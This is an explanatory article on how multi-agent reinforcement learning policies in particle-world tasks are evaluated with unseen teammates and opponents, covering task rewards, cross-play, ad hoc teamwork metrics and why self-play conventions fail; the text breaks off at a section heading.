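# How multi-agent reinforcement learning policies perform with unseen teammates and opponents in particle-world tasks

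## What are particle-world tasks, and who counts as an unseen agent?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each changing its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and in current work this is almost always a neural network. Researchers usually train a group of agents together and then score the same group, which is called self-play. A self-play score does not measure how a policy performs with a teammate or opponent that took no part in its training.

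Particle worlds are small two-dimensional simulations that take little compute to run, in which disc-shaped agents cover landmarks, chase or block one another, or exchange signals. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard collection, the multi-agent particle environment (MPE). MPE is built on a simulator that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had used to study how language emerges among agents. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) names MPE and a set of StarCraft combat tasks as the two most used environments in the field.

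### The world

An MPE world contains agents and landmarks, all circles on a plane. The documentation of the maintained version, Farama Foundation's *MPE*, gives the defaults. Agents and landmarks typically start at random points between −1 and 1 on each axis, so they are usually one or two units apart. At each step, an agent that can move chooses among five actions: do nothing, or push itself left, right, down or up. Some agents can also broadcast a symbol, and others can only broadcast. An episode ends after 25 steps.

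Because the actions are pushes, agents carry momentum. In the copy of the physics code in OpenRL, a reinforcement-learning library, each step lasts 0.1 units of time, and damping removes a quarter of an agent's velocity per step. Agents start in a square 2 units wide, and one with a top speed of 1.0 can cover at most 2.5 units in an episode, so a policy has very little time to observe an unfamiliar agent.

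Each agent observes a short list of numbers. In the cooperative navigation task with three agents and three landmarks, the list has 18 entries: the agent's own velocity and position (4), the relative positions of the landmarks (6) and of the other agents (4), and a message channel (4) that stays at zero because these agents are silent. The list omits the other agents' velocities, so a policy without memory cannot tell which way a teammate is heading. It also contains nothing that reveals how a teammate was trained. With N agents and N landmarks, the list has 6N entries, so adding a fourth agent and a fourth landmark lengthens it to 24, and a network with 18 inputs must be changed to accept it.

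Two agents collide when the distance between their centres falls below the sum of their radii. In cooperative navigation each radius is 0.15, so agents touch when their centres are 0.3 apart, which is a large distance relative to the size of the field.

### Who earns what

Lowe and colleagues used six tasks. The names in the code differ from the names in their paper, and later authors use both.

| Task | Name in the code | Default agents | Length of observation |
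|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Simple Spread | 3 agents | 18 |
| Predator-prey | Simple Tag | 3 predators, 1 prey | predator 16, prey 14 |
| Keep-away | Simple Push | 1 agent, 1 adversary | agent 19, adversary 8 |
| Physical deception | Simple Adversary | 2 agents, 1 adversary | agent 10, adversary 8 |
| Speaker-listener | Simple Speaker Listener | 1 speaker, 1 listener | speaker 3, listener 11 |
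| Covert communication | Simple Crypto | Alice, Bob, Eve | Alice and Bob 8, Eve 4 |

In cooperative navigation the agents must cover all the landmarks without bumping into one another. In the maintained version, Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, agent i's reward at each step is

$$r_i = -(1-\lambda)\sum_{l}\min_{j}\lVert x_j - x_l\rVert \;-\; \lambda\, c_i ,$$

where $x_j$ is the position of agent j, $x_l$ the position of landmark l, $c_i$ the number of agents touching agent i, and λ a weight with a default of 0.5. Everyone shares the distance term, while each agent pays for its own collisions. No landmark belongs to any particular agent. Three agents can divide three landmarks in six ways, and a team needs some convention for choosing among them: one of several equally good ways to divide or time a joint task, which works only if all teammates follow it.

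In predator-prey, three slower predators chase one faster prey on a field with two obstacles. The prey's top speed is 1.3 and the predators' is 1.0, so a lone predator cannot win a straight chase. The prey loses 10 points of reward for each collision with a predator. It also receives a penalty that rises near and beyond the edge of the field, since it could otherwise run away. Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* gives every predator a reward of 10 whenever any predator touches the prey, so a predator that hangs back receives as much as the one that makes the catch.

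In keep-away, as Lowe and colleagues describe it, cooperating agents know which landmark is the target and receive more reward the closer they get to it. Adversaries don't know which landmark is the target, but they try to push the agents away from it and occupy it themselves. The maintained version, Farama Foundation's *Simple Push*, has one agent and one adversary. The adversary's reward is the agent's distance to the target minus its own.

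In physical deception, a lone adversary tries to reach a target landmark but, unlike the two cooperating agents, does not observe which of two landmarks is the target. The cooperating agents earn more when the nearer of them is close to the target and when the adversary is far from it, so their best plan is to split up and cover both landmarks. The adversary can infer the target only from their movements, so it learns to interpret how those particular opponents move.

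In the speaker-listener task, which Lowe and colleagues call cooperative communication, a speaker guides a listener to a goal landmark. The speaker sees the goal's colour but cannot move, and can only emit one of three symbols. The listener can move, and it sees three landmarks and receives the symbol, but does not see which landmark is the goal. Both agents receive more reward the closer the listener gets to the goal. The task does not set in advance which symbol stands for which colour.

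Covert communication involves no movement. Alice must send Bob one bit over a public channel while Eve listens in, and Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve lacks. In Farama Foundation's *Simple Crypto*, Alice and Bob gain 2 if Bob recovers the bit and lose 2 if Eve does, while Eve loses 2 if she fails and gets 0 if she succeeds. The two sides' rewards sum to zero when Bob is right but to −2 when he is wrong, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

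Researchers disagree about how much these tasks demand of teammates. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, chose four of them to test coordination because they thought rewards depended heavily on joint actions. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, thought that one agent's actions often have little effect on the others, and that a policy can score well in many of the tasks without much cooperation. Both views have some merit because the tasks differ. In the signalling task, a listener that cannot understand the speaker has no guidance. In cooperative navigation, the Farama Foundation notes, agents can learn to cover landmarks greedily from local information alone. An unfamiliar teammate would therefore probably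 hurt performance more in the signalling task than in navigation, and an average over MPE tasks can hide that difference.

### The same thing in symbols

Researchers usually describe these tasks as partially observable Markov games. A game has N agents, and its state s records every position, velocity and message. Agent i receives an observation $o_i$ instead of the full state and draws an action $a_i$ from its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives the probability of each next state, and in MPE this function is the physics. Agent i then receives a reward $r_i$, which may depend on all agents' actions.

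The quantity each agent tries to raise is its expected return,

$$J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_i^t\Big],$$

the average, over random starts and random actions, of the rewards up to the last step H, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a reward on the 25th step counts for about 0.29 of the same reward on the first. The important part of the formula is the bracket on the left. Agent i's expected return is a function of all N policies, and it makes no sense to ask how good $\pi_i$ is until someone has filled in the rest.

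### How the policies learn

Most algorithms in this field are based on two ideas. Value-based learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient learning adjusts the weights of the policy network directly, so that actions with high returns become more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two by training a policy, called the actor, with value estimates from a second network, called the critic.

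With several learners the estimates go stale, since every agent's policy keeps changing while the others learn from it. The common answer is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions; afterwards each policy runs on its own observation alone. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), does this by giving each agent a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ can be the observations of all the agents together. The critic learns to match the target

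$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_j' = \mu_j'(o_j'),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation, with each agent's next action supplied by $\mu_j'$, a slowly updated copy of its policy. (Primes on $\mathbf{x}$, o and a mark the next step.) Because every agent has its own critic, the agents' rewards may conflict.

In the speaker-listener task, the MADDPG listener reached the right landmark 84.0% of the time, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Listeners trained by the older methods tended to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. Later work has weakened the case that a centralised critic is necessary. Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms, and on this task an independent learner called IPPO reached a return of −13.10, against −13.56 for MADDPG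 (closer to zero is better). MADDPG did worse than nearly all the others on most tasks, which they attributed to the approximation that lets it handle discrete actions. All of these scores come from self-play.

Five other algorithms come up often. In IQL (independent Q-learning), each agent learns its own Q-function and treats the other agents as part of the environment. VDN (value decomposition networks) trains these Q-functions jointly, assuming that the team's value is their sum. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing network, designed so that combining each agent's highest-valued action gives the highest-valued joint action. IPPO and MAPPO are the independent and multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues,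 2021) defines them as differing only in the value network's input during training, which is local observations in IPPO and global information in MAPPO.

Many implementations also use parameter sharing, in which several agents use one network, often with the agent's index as an extra input so that they can still behave differently. Papoudakis and colleagues found that parameter sharing helped most algorithms in MPE, especially in speaker-listener and predator-prey. An agent trained this way has only trained with partners that share its weights. An agent from another run has different weights, even if it was trained with the same algorithm.

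### Why a new agent makes a new problem

Take agent i's point of view. It controls only $a_i$, so the world it experiences has the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The other policies sit inside the formula, next to the physics. If someone swaps $\pi_j$ for another policy, $P_i$ changes although P has not, and agent i is now acting in an environment it did not train in. Suppose a listener has learned that symbol 1 means the red landmark, and a new speaker uses symbol 2 for red. The landmarks, the bodies and the reward are exactly as before, and the listener goes to the wrong place.

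MADDPG's critic solves only part of this problem. Because the critic takes every agent's action as input, the next state no longer depends on which policies chose those actions, so the one-step prediction still holds when a partner changes. The return, however, still depends on the partners' policies. The target y uses the current training partners' policies to fill in future actions, so $Q_i$ estimates the return if those partners keep the same policies. The critic is not used after training, which leaves an actor whose weights are fitted to its training partners. Lowe and colleagues recognized this danger, at least for competitive tasks, and tried training with ensembles of policies as a remedy.

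### Who counts as unseen

The other agents' policies, the team composition, and the environment can all change between training and testing. In the first case, only the policies $\pi_j$ change and the roles stay the same, as when trained predators face a prey from a different training run. A new team composition changes the number or kinds of agents, and usually the length of the observations too. A new map or new physics, such as extra obstacles or slower bodies, changes P. Work on unseen agents covers new policies and new team compositions. Coping with new maps and physics is a separate skill, and a policy might have one skill without the other.

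Other test suites make a similar distinction between the environment and the unfamiliar agents in it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the layout and physics the "substrate" and the unfamiliar agents the "background population", and it assumes that the agents under test already know the substrate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same distinction to agents built on language models. In MPE, the two can be hard to separate. The setting N in Simple Spread controls the number of both agents and landmarks, so a test with a larger team also has more landmarks. Simple Tag has separate settings for predators, prey and obstacles, so an experiment can change the number of agents while keeping the number of obstacles fixed.

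An unseen agent is a teammate or opponent whose policy the tested agent did not encounter in training. That policy may come from a different algorithm, a hand-written rule, or even the same algorithm trained from another random seed. A test is zero-shot if the tested agent gets no further training before or during it, though the agent may still react to what it observes within the episode.

Training new partners of this kind now takes very little time. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote MPE to run on graphics processors and completed 1,024 QMIX training runs in 198.4 seconds, while a single run with an older library took an hour and ten minutes. But for coordination with unseen partners, they recommend the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked as the minimum test and do not include MPE.

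An uncontrolled agent, whose policy the learning algorithm must take as given, is not necessarily unseen. Papoudakis and colleagues wanted purely cooperative tasks, so they used frozen policies for the prey in predator-prey and the adversary in physical deception. They obtained these policies by training all the agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes. The frozen prey is uncontrolled but not unseen, because the predators face it throughout training and again in the test.

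### Versions of the tasks

That frozen prey is one of several reasons why scores from different papers are rarely comparable. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), the prey learns alongside the predators. The MADDPG prey scored slightly lower because the MADDPG predators had become better hunters, so its lower score did not mean its policy was worse. When the prey is frozen, a predator's score measures how well it does against a fixed opponent, but only that one.

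Reported rewards can also differ for identical behaviour. If a three-agent navigation team's summed distance to the landmarks is exactly 1 at every step, with no collisions, each agent scores −12.5 over 25 steps under the default weighting. Each would score −25 if an implementation counted the distance term in full, and a paper that added those scores across the three agents would report −75. Collision counts can differ too. In the source code of Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the reward function skips the comparison of an agent with itself, but a diagnostic function in the same file does not, so it counts a collision for every agent at every step even when no agents touch.

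OpenAI has archived the original particle-world code, and development has moved to MPE2, which adds three environments. Its release 1.1.1 dates from September 2026. MPE2 can limit each agent's view to its nearest neighbours, end an episode early on success, or start the prey at half speed. For physical deception, Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary* warns that a restricted view may make the task unsolvable, since agents that cannot see every landmark cannot cover them all.

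Papers also use names inconsistently. Yu and colleagues call Spread "the physical deception task", but in Lowe and colleagues' paper that name refers to a different game, which includes an adversary. The name "MADDPG" also covers several variants. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) notes some with recurrent networks, which have a memory of earlier steps, and some that share weights across agents. Both features could affect how a policy performs with unseen agents. Comparisons are safest within a single paper, where the same code scores every policy.

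## How is performance with unseen agents measured?

The easiest test with unseen agents is cross-play. A researcher trains the same algorithm several times from different random seeds, then swaps agents between the trained teams, so no other agents are needed. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a measure based on cross-play called joint-policy correlation, which is the share of reward that agents lose when their partners come from another run.

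### Exchanging agents between training runs

In a two-player game, every training run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The experimenter pairs each player 1 with each player 2, runs 100 episodes per pair, and enters the pair's mean total reward in a square table, the cross-play matrix. Pairs that learned together lie on the diagonal, and pairs of strangers fill the other cells. If D is the mean of the diagonal and O the mean of everything else, the proportional loss is

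$$R = \frac{D - O}{D}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues measured R in grid games where two agents see only part of the map. In laser tag, where an agent scores by hitting the other with a light beam, pairs trained together averaged a reward of 30.44 on the smallest map, and pairs trained apart averaged 20.03. This gives an R of 0.342, meaning that policies lost about a third of their reward because their partner came from a different seed. The loss was 62.5% and 71.7% on two larger maps, where agents see a smaller share of the field. It was only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples and 2.2% in one about reaching two destinations, presumably because those games require little coordination. R can therefore be small even when a policy is not flexible.

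R also doesn't show how well the agents play. In the destination game, a training method designed to reduce the loss brought R slightly below zero, but its mixed pairs averaged 91.5, compared with 106.3 for mixed pairs of ordinary learners. Choosing by R alone would select the worse policies, so D and O need to be reported with it.

Many returns in particle worlds are negative, which can make the formula misleading. Suppose cooperative navigation teams score −20 when their agents trained together and −30 when they trained apart. The formula gives (−20 + 30)/(−20) = −0.5, which looks like a 50% gain even though the mixed teams did worse. Lanctot and colleagues presented the simple formula for games with non-negative rewards. For navigation, the plain difference D − O is safer.

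With more players, the matrix becomes a larger array. Three predators and five training runs give 5³ = 125 possible teams, of which 5 are intact and 120 are mixed. Half of the mixed teams still contain two predators that trained together, so O combines results from teams with one newcomer and teams of three strangers. For large teams, Lanctot and colleagues suggest sampling some of the combinations. Where roles differ, as with a speaker and a listener, they recommend a separate loss for each role, since a change of partner may hurt one more than the other.

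### Varying the number of strangers

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that systematically varies the mix of controlled and unfamiliar agents. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything beforehand. Most work on it controls only one agent in the team, but in this paper the learning algorithm controls N agents in a team of M.

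To compute the M-N cross-play score for teams A and B, the experimenter starts with one agent from A and M − 1 agents from B, and records the mean return over 128 episodes. Then come two agents from A, then three, up to M − 1. The score is the average over these mixtures:

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{N=1}^{M-1} J(N \text{ from } A,\; M-N \text{ from } B),$$

where J is the mean return of the mixed team. For three predators, that makes two mixtures and 256 episodes for each pair of training runs.

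A small game from the same paper illustrates why testing N = 1 is not enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. A single controlled agent playing with two of them wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does. If two controlled agents use identical copies of one policy, which chooses 1 with some fixed probability, they win at most 4/9 of the time. If one of them always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win 2/3 of the time. Controlled agents may therefore need to coordinate with one another as well as with the uncontrolled agents, and a test with only one controlled agent cannot measure whether they do.

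The sum runs over every mixture, so the score of A with B equals the score of B with A. A low score shows that two teams work badly together, but not which team causes the problem. The average over N also loses information. A score of 10 could mean 10 with one stranger and 10 with two, or 20 with one and 0 with two.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the score on their own predator-prey task. The team earns a point only when at least two predators touch the prey in the same step, so one skilled predator cannot raise a badly matched team's score by itself, as it could under the standard reward.

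### Holding agents back from training

Cross-play suits policies that trained only with their own team. If a policy trains with a collection of partners, the experimenter must keep some agents out of training and use them for the test.

*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) measures performance with unseen agents in a version of the speaker-listener task. The researchers made the agents differ by blocking one or two of the seven message bits available to each speaker, so that listeners learned to interpret different codes. They then trained a new speaker with six listeners, used four others as a validation set to choose which version of the speaker to keep, and reserved four more for the final test. If they had chosen the version by its test score, the test listeners would no longer have been entirely unseen. A plain MADDPG speaker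 averaged −11.66 with its training listeners and −18.99 with the test listeners (closer to zero is better).

Grover and colleagues chose the 14 listeners from a pool of 28 because no method had trained a useful speaker with the full pool. They kept the listeners that had earned the highest rewards in their own training. The test therefore measures performance with unfamiliar listeners that are fairly good at the task.

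The same paper offers the agent-interaction graph as a way to draw such splits. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if the data includes episodes they played together. Weak generalisation means success on a new edge between known agents, such as Alice and Bob, who both appear in the training data but never as a pair. Strong generalisation means success with new nodes, such as Charlie, who does not appear in training at all. Before the strong test, however, Grover and colleagues let the system observe a few of Charlie's episodes with known agents. The network weights may stay fixed, but the policy starts with more information than it would have at a first meeting.

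These labels describe what the data contained, which can differ from what the acting policy has encountered. For example, Bob is an unseen teammate for Alice if her policy has never played with him, even though a learned component that summarises how other agents behave may have been trained on plenty of data about him.

In the particle world, results differed greatly between new pairings of known agents and new agents. Grover and colleagues divided the distance between summaries of the same agent's episodes by the distance between summaries of different agents' episodes. A ratio near 1 means that the summaries barely identify the agent. The ratio was between 0.50 and 0.58 for new pairings of known agents, and between 0.82 and 0.86 for new agents.

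### Populations built for testing

Researchers who each make their own test agents cannot easily compare results. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, addressed this with a suite of grid games and ready-made background populations that no agent may train with. In a test scenario, agents from the trained group, the focal population, fill some of the places and background agents fill the rest. The main score is the mean return of the focal agents alone:

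$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

with m the number of focal agents and R<sub>i</sub> the return of agent i.

In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether their behaviour still works when a few unfamiliar agents join them. In visitor mode, focal agents are the minority and may have to adopt the convention the other agents already follow. In a third mode, universalisation, copies of one focal policy fill every place. This reveals policies that work only when another agent does a different part of the task. An algorithm called OPRE did well in most scenarios of a chemistry game but badly in the universalisation scenario, because its agents had specialised.

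The designers built some background agents by rewarding them for particular events, and others by using a short script to chain learned behaviours. One scripted agent cleans a polluted river only while others are cleaning. The resulting test scenarios revealed failures that did not appear in self-play. In two of the games, agents trained on shared reward matched the self-play scores of selfish agents, but their scores fell closer to random play in the scenarios. Because they had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, defectors exploited them.

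Returns differ in scale from game to game, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them to give the worst agent in each scenario 0 and the best 1. They included an agent that acts at random as a rough floor, and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario as a rough ceiling. Both bounds sometimes failed. In one cooking scenario of *Melting Pot 2.0*, the random agent beat every trained agent by staying out of the way of competent cooks. Exploiters did no better than random in more than ten scenarios. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent scored so badly that all the trained agents looked good by comparison, though none had learned to cooperate.

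### Comparing with a best response

Experimenters can get a more precise ceiling by training a separate specialist for each test partner. The specialist approximates a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) based a test kit for zero-shot coordination with unseen partners on this approach and tried it on the cooking game Overcooked and a football simulator.

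The kit first generates candidate partners by changing their rewards. Each candidate earns the normal game reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a dish:

$$r_w = r + \phi^{\top} w,$$

where φ records which events occurred and w sets how much the candidate gains or loses from each. A second agent, paid only the normal reward, trains alongside the candidate and becomes its approximate best response. The kit then selects a varied subset of candidates. It judges variety by the best responses, because two partners can behave differently and still call for the same behaviour from a teammate. Finally, it adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners.

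For a tested policy π and a partner k, the score is

$$\frac{J(\pi, k)}{J(\widehat{BR}(k), k)},$$

the return that π achieves with the partner, divided by the return that the specialist achieves with the same partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the aggregate over partners best-response proximity.

To see what the division adds, suppose a predator policy hunts with three different teammates, and the score is the average number of joint catches per episode.

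| Teammate | Catches with the tested policy | Catches with a best response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Clumsy stranger | 6 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Skilled stranger | 6 | 20 | 0.30 |

The tested policy makes 6 catches with each stranger. Even a specialist makes only 7 with the clumsy stranger, so the tested policy has done nearly as well as anyone could there. The skilled stranger could have made 20 catches with a suitable teammate, and the missing 14 are due to incompatibility. The training partner's row is needed to support that explanation, because if the ratio were 0.30 there too, it would be more likely that the tested policy hunts badly with everyone.

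A weak opponent raises raw scores, whereas a weak partner lowers them. Suppose predators catch a weak prey 15 times and an evasive prey 5 times, while a specialist team would catch them 30 and 6 times, respectively. The predators' raw score is higher against the weak prey, but their score relative to the specialist team's is higher against the evasive prey (0.83 versus 0.50).

If the specialist has not finished learning, the ratio's denominator is too small and the tested policy looks better than it is. The ratio is also very noisy when no policy can score much with the partner. Negative returns are again a problem, because worse play raises the ratio. For example, a return of −30 divided by a specialist's −20 is 1.5. Subtracting a common floor from both returns fixes this. If the floor is a random policy's score of −60 with the same partner, the ratio becomes (−30 + 60)/(−20 + 60) = 0.75.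 The floor then needs checking, given what happened in the cooking scenario.

Some evidence suggests that the kit's partners are realistic. On two kitchen layouts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five algorithms by their scores with human players and, separately, with several kinds of artificial partner. The rankings with the kit's partners had rank correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with the human rankings, compared with 0.70 and 0.10 for partners trained by self-play. The sample is small, and the comparison includes no human play in particle worlds.

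### How far the test agents lie from training

All of these protocols depend on who the test agents are. They can be ranked roughly by their distance from the agents in training.

| Test agent | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, new seed | The policy does not depend on the conventions of one run | Habits that this algorithm never produces |
| New algorithm, same reward | The policy copes with other solutions to the same task | Partners with different aims |
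| New reward | The policy copes with different preferences | Behaviour outside the designer's list of events |
| Hand-written rule | The policy copes with one known behaviour | Behaviour that nobody thought to write down |
| Agent trained to cause failure | The policy withstands the worst attack found so far | Stronger attacks, and ordinary partners |

The phrase "out of distribution" can refer to any of these. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues tested with unseen teams from new seeds of the same five algorithms used to produce the training teams, the kind of unseen agent most similar to those seen in training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) treats the first two rows of the table separately. It reports self-play, cross-play, and "held-out" cross-play with partners from other training methods, as well as a study with 40 people.

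Partners with altered rewards are now common in cooking games. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 of them per layout and tests each in both roles, because the two cooks may see different things. Testing newcomers in more than one position also makes sense in particle worlds, because a newcomer may behave differently in place 1 than in place 3 if a shared network receives the agent's index as an input.

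Hand-written agents make failures easier to explain. *PopGen* (2026) has four such agents for a predator-prey game with rabbits and stags. One chases only rabbits, and another chases only stags and scores nothing unless its partner joins in. If a policy fails only with the stag hunter, its weakness is easy to identify. But hand-written agents usually don't respond when the tested agent tries to agree on a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) therefore adds a second set of test partners, trained as best responses to different subsets of the hand-written ones. These partners adapt, and the tested agent has to find out which conventions each one can support.

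The ranking is only approximate. A hand-written predator that runs at the nearest prey may be easier to work with than a predator trained with a new random seed that has learned the opposite convention. Finding out which partner is harder for a given policy requires measuring the policy's score with each one.

Agents trained to cause failure are useful mainly as opponents. For competitive games, Lanctot and colleagues used a measure called NashConv,

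$$\sum_i \Big[\max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma)\Big],$$

which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a large value means that someone can exploit the current policies. Lanctot and colleagues computed it for a poker game with six cards. A particle world has continuous positions, and there the experimenter has to train the attacker. An unsuccessful attacker may mean that the policy is robust, or merely that the attacker learned poorly.

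Testing with a teammate trained to cause failure is much less informative, because if a speaker deliberately sends meaningless symbols, no listener can do well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues include the normal game reward in every partner's reward, partly to prevent sabotage. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues assume that uncontrolled teammates are not working against the team.

### Averages, seeds and the choice of tasks

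A policy can have an acceptable average score and still fail completely with some partners. If it is tested with twelve partners and has a ratio of 0.9 with nine of them and 0 with the other three, the mean is 0.675, which could also result from mediocre play with everyone. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters before averaging, is 0.9 because it excludes all three failures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use this statistic across partners, and *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* recommends it across tasks because it resists outliers. But with unseen partners, the outliers may be the failures the test was meant to find. Reporting the score for each partner, or at least the lowest one, avoids this problem.

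Averages over scenarios can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 held-out scenarios. The researchers estimated each entry's cooperative abilities from its results and each scenario's demands. The top entries were more likely to score high where cooperation was not needed, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner had used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular games.

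The number of training runs limits the precision of all these measures. In the predator-prey experiment of Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, QMIX teams scored 23.3 in self-play with a standard error of 8.8, from three runs. A conventional 95% interval for three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either way, or about 38 points, which is more than the score. Ten runs with the same spread would reduce that to about 11 points. Running more episodes would not help much, because it averages out the random starting positions but not the differences between training runs.

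Cross-play matrices can make the evidence look larger than it is. Five training runs of a two-player game fill 20 off-diagonal cells, but one odd policy affects every cell in its row. Treating the cells as independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow, so it is better to resample whole training runs. The standardised protocol recommends ten runs and 95% intervals. A third of the 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning reviewed for the protocol gave no proper estimate of uncertainty.

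The choice of tasks can also change a conclusion. The same researchers reanalysed published StarCraft results in which QMIX beat VDN across 14 maps, and found a selection of six maps on which the two performed equally. In studies of unseen teammates, a task is a poor test if it has no competing conventions for a method to cope with. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues left out cooperative navigation for that reason, after finding that teams from different seeds worked together on it with little loss. That was sensible for comparing methods, but the losses on the remaining tasks are probably larger than a random choice of tasks would give.

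Some current work does not rely on particle worlds for the final test. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes using MPE to check whether a model has learned to tell teammates apart, Overcooked to measure coordination with unseen partners, and Melting Pot to test robustness across larger populations.

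## Why do teams trained together fail with unfamiliar teammates?

The smallest case has two agents, A and B, and two landmarks, one on the left and one on the right. The team scores 1 if they finish on different landmarks and 0 if they finish on the same one. In one training run, A learns to go left and B learns to go right. In a second run, they learn the reverse. Both teams score 1 in self-play. But if A comes from the first run and B from the second, both go left and the team scores 0. The other mixed pair also scores 0, because both agents go right. All four agents are competent, and the mixed pairs fail only because their agents learned different conventions.

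Self-play pushes a team into one convention or the other even though the task favours neither. Suppose A goes left with probability p and B goes left with probability q. The team's expected score is

$$J = p(1-q) + (1-p)q,$$

which changes with q at the rate 1 − 2p. While A chooses evenly (p = 0.5), B neither gains nor loses by leaning to one side. But if A's random starting weights make it go left 51% of the time, B earns slightly more by going right, and the more B goes right, the more A earns by going left. Training amplifies the small initial lean until both agents are certain of their side. Another random seed can start the lean in the opposite direction.

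Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe such conventions in terms of symmetry. A symmetry is a relabelling of a game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the names "left" and "right", for example, turns the first team's convention into the second's. Their example adds a safe option. Two players each choose one of three actions. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. In a population split evenly between the two conventions, the average score is 0, whereas a player who always chose the third action would get 1 with anyone. Ordinary self-play training passes over the third action because either convention scores 2 in self-play.

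Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested a version of the two-landmark problem on a grid. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different goal squares. Each goal is equally far from both agents. Agents trained by self-play with IPPO on this one layout coordinated poorly with partners from other training runs. The researchers then used the same algorithm but randomised the starting and goal positions in every episode, leaving the original layout out of training. On that layout, agents from different runs earned a normalised reward of 0.931, while an ideal partner that always responds correctly would earn 0.955.

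One likely reason is that agents in the fixed layout can only use an arbitrary rule to decide who goes where. With random positions, one division of the goals usually involves less travel than the other, and agents that learn to choose the shorter one will agree without having trained together. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither division is shorter on the symmetrical test layout. The agents presumably also learned to respond to each other's first moves.

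Cooperative navigation in MPE also has random positions. If each team learned a fixed assignment of agents to landmarks, an agent joining two from another run would have a one-in-three chance of heading for the landmark they leave free. If all three agents came from separate runs, the chance that they all headed for different landmarks would be 6/27, or 22%. But each agent sees every position, so all three could instead work out the division with the shortest total distance and take their own part in it. Agents that had learned this rule in different runs would divide the landmarks without conflict. Whether agents from different runs can work together therefore depends on which kind of solution training finds.

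### Favourite landmarks

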